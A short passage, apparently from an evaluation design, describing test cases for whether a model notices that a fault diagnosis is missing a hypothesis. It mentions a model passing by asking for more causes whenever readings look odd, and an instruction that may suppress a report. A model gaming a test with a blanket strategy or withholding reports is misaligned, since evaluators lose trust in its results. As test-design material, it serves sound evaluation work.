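| Requests track the missing hypothesis | 10% | 60% |

Some cases should include a faulty sensor or bad luck, with readings as surprising as those from the missing fault. Otherwise a model could pass by asking for more causes whenever the readings looked odd. Half the runs should include an instruction to always name a cause, because Kumar's results suggest that such an instruction can suppress a report without removing whatever would have produced it.

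The last group of cases would test for version (d). The manual would describe one machine, but the readings would come from several machines sharing the work. A copy that asked for more possible faults would have noticed that something was wrong but misjudged what, since it would need a new description of the machine instead.
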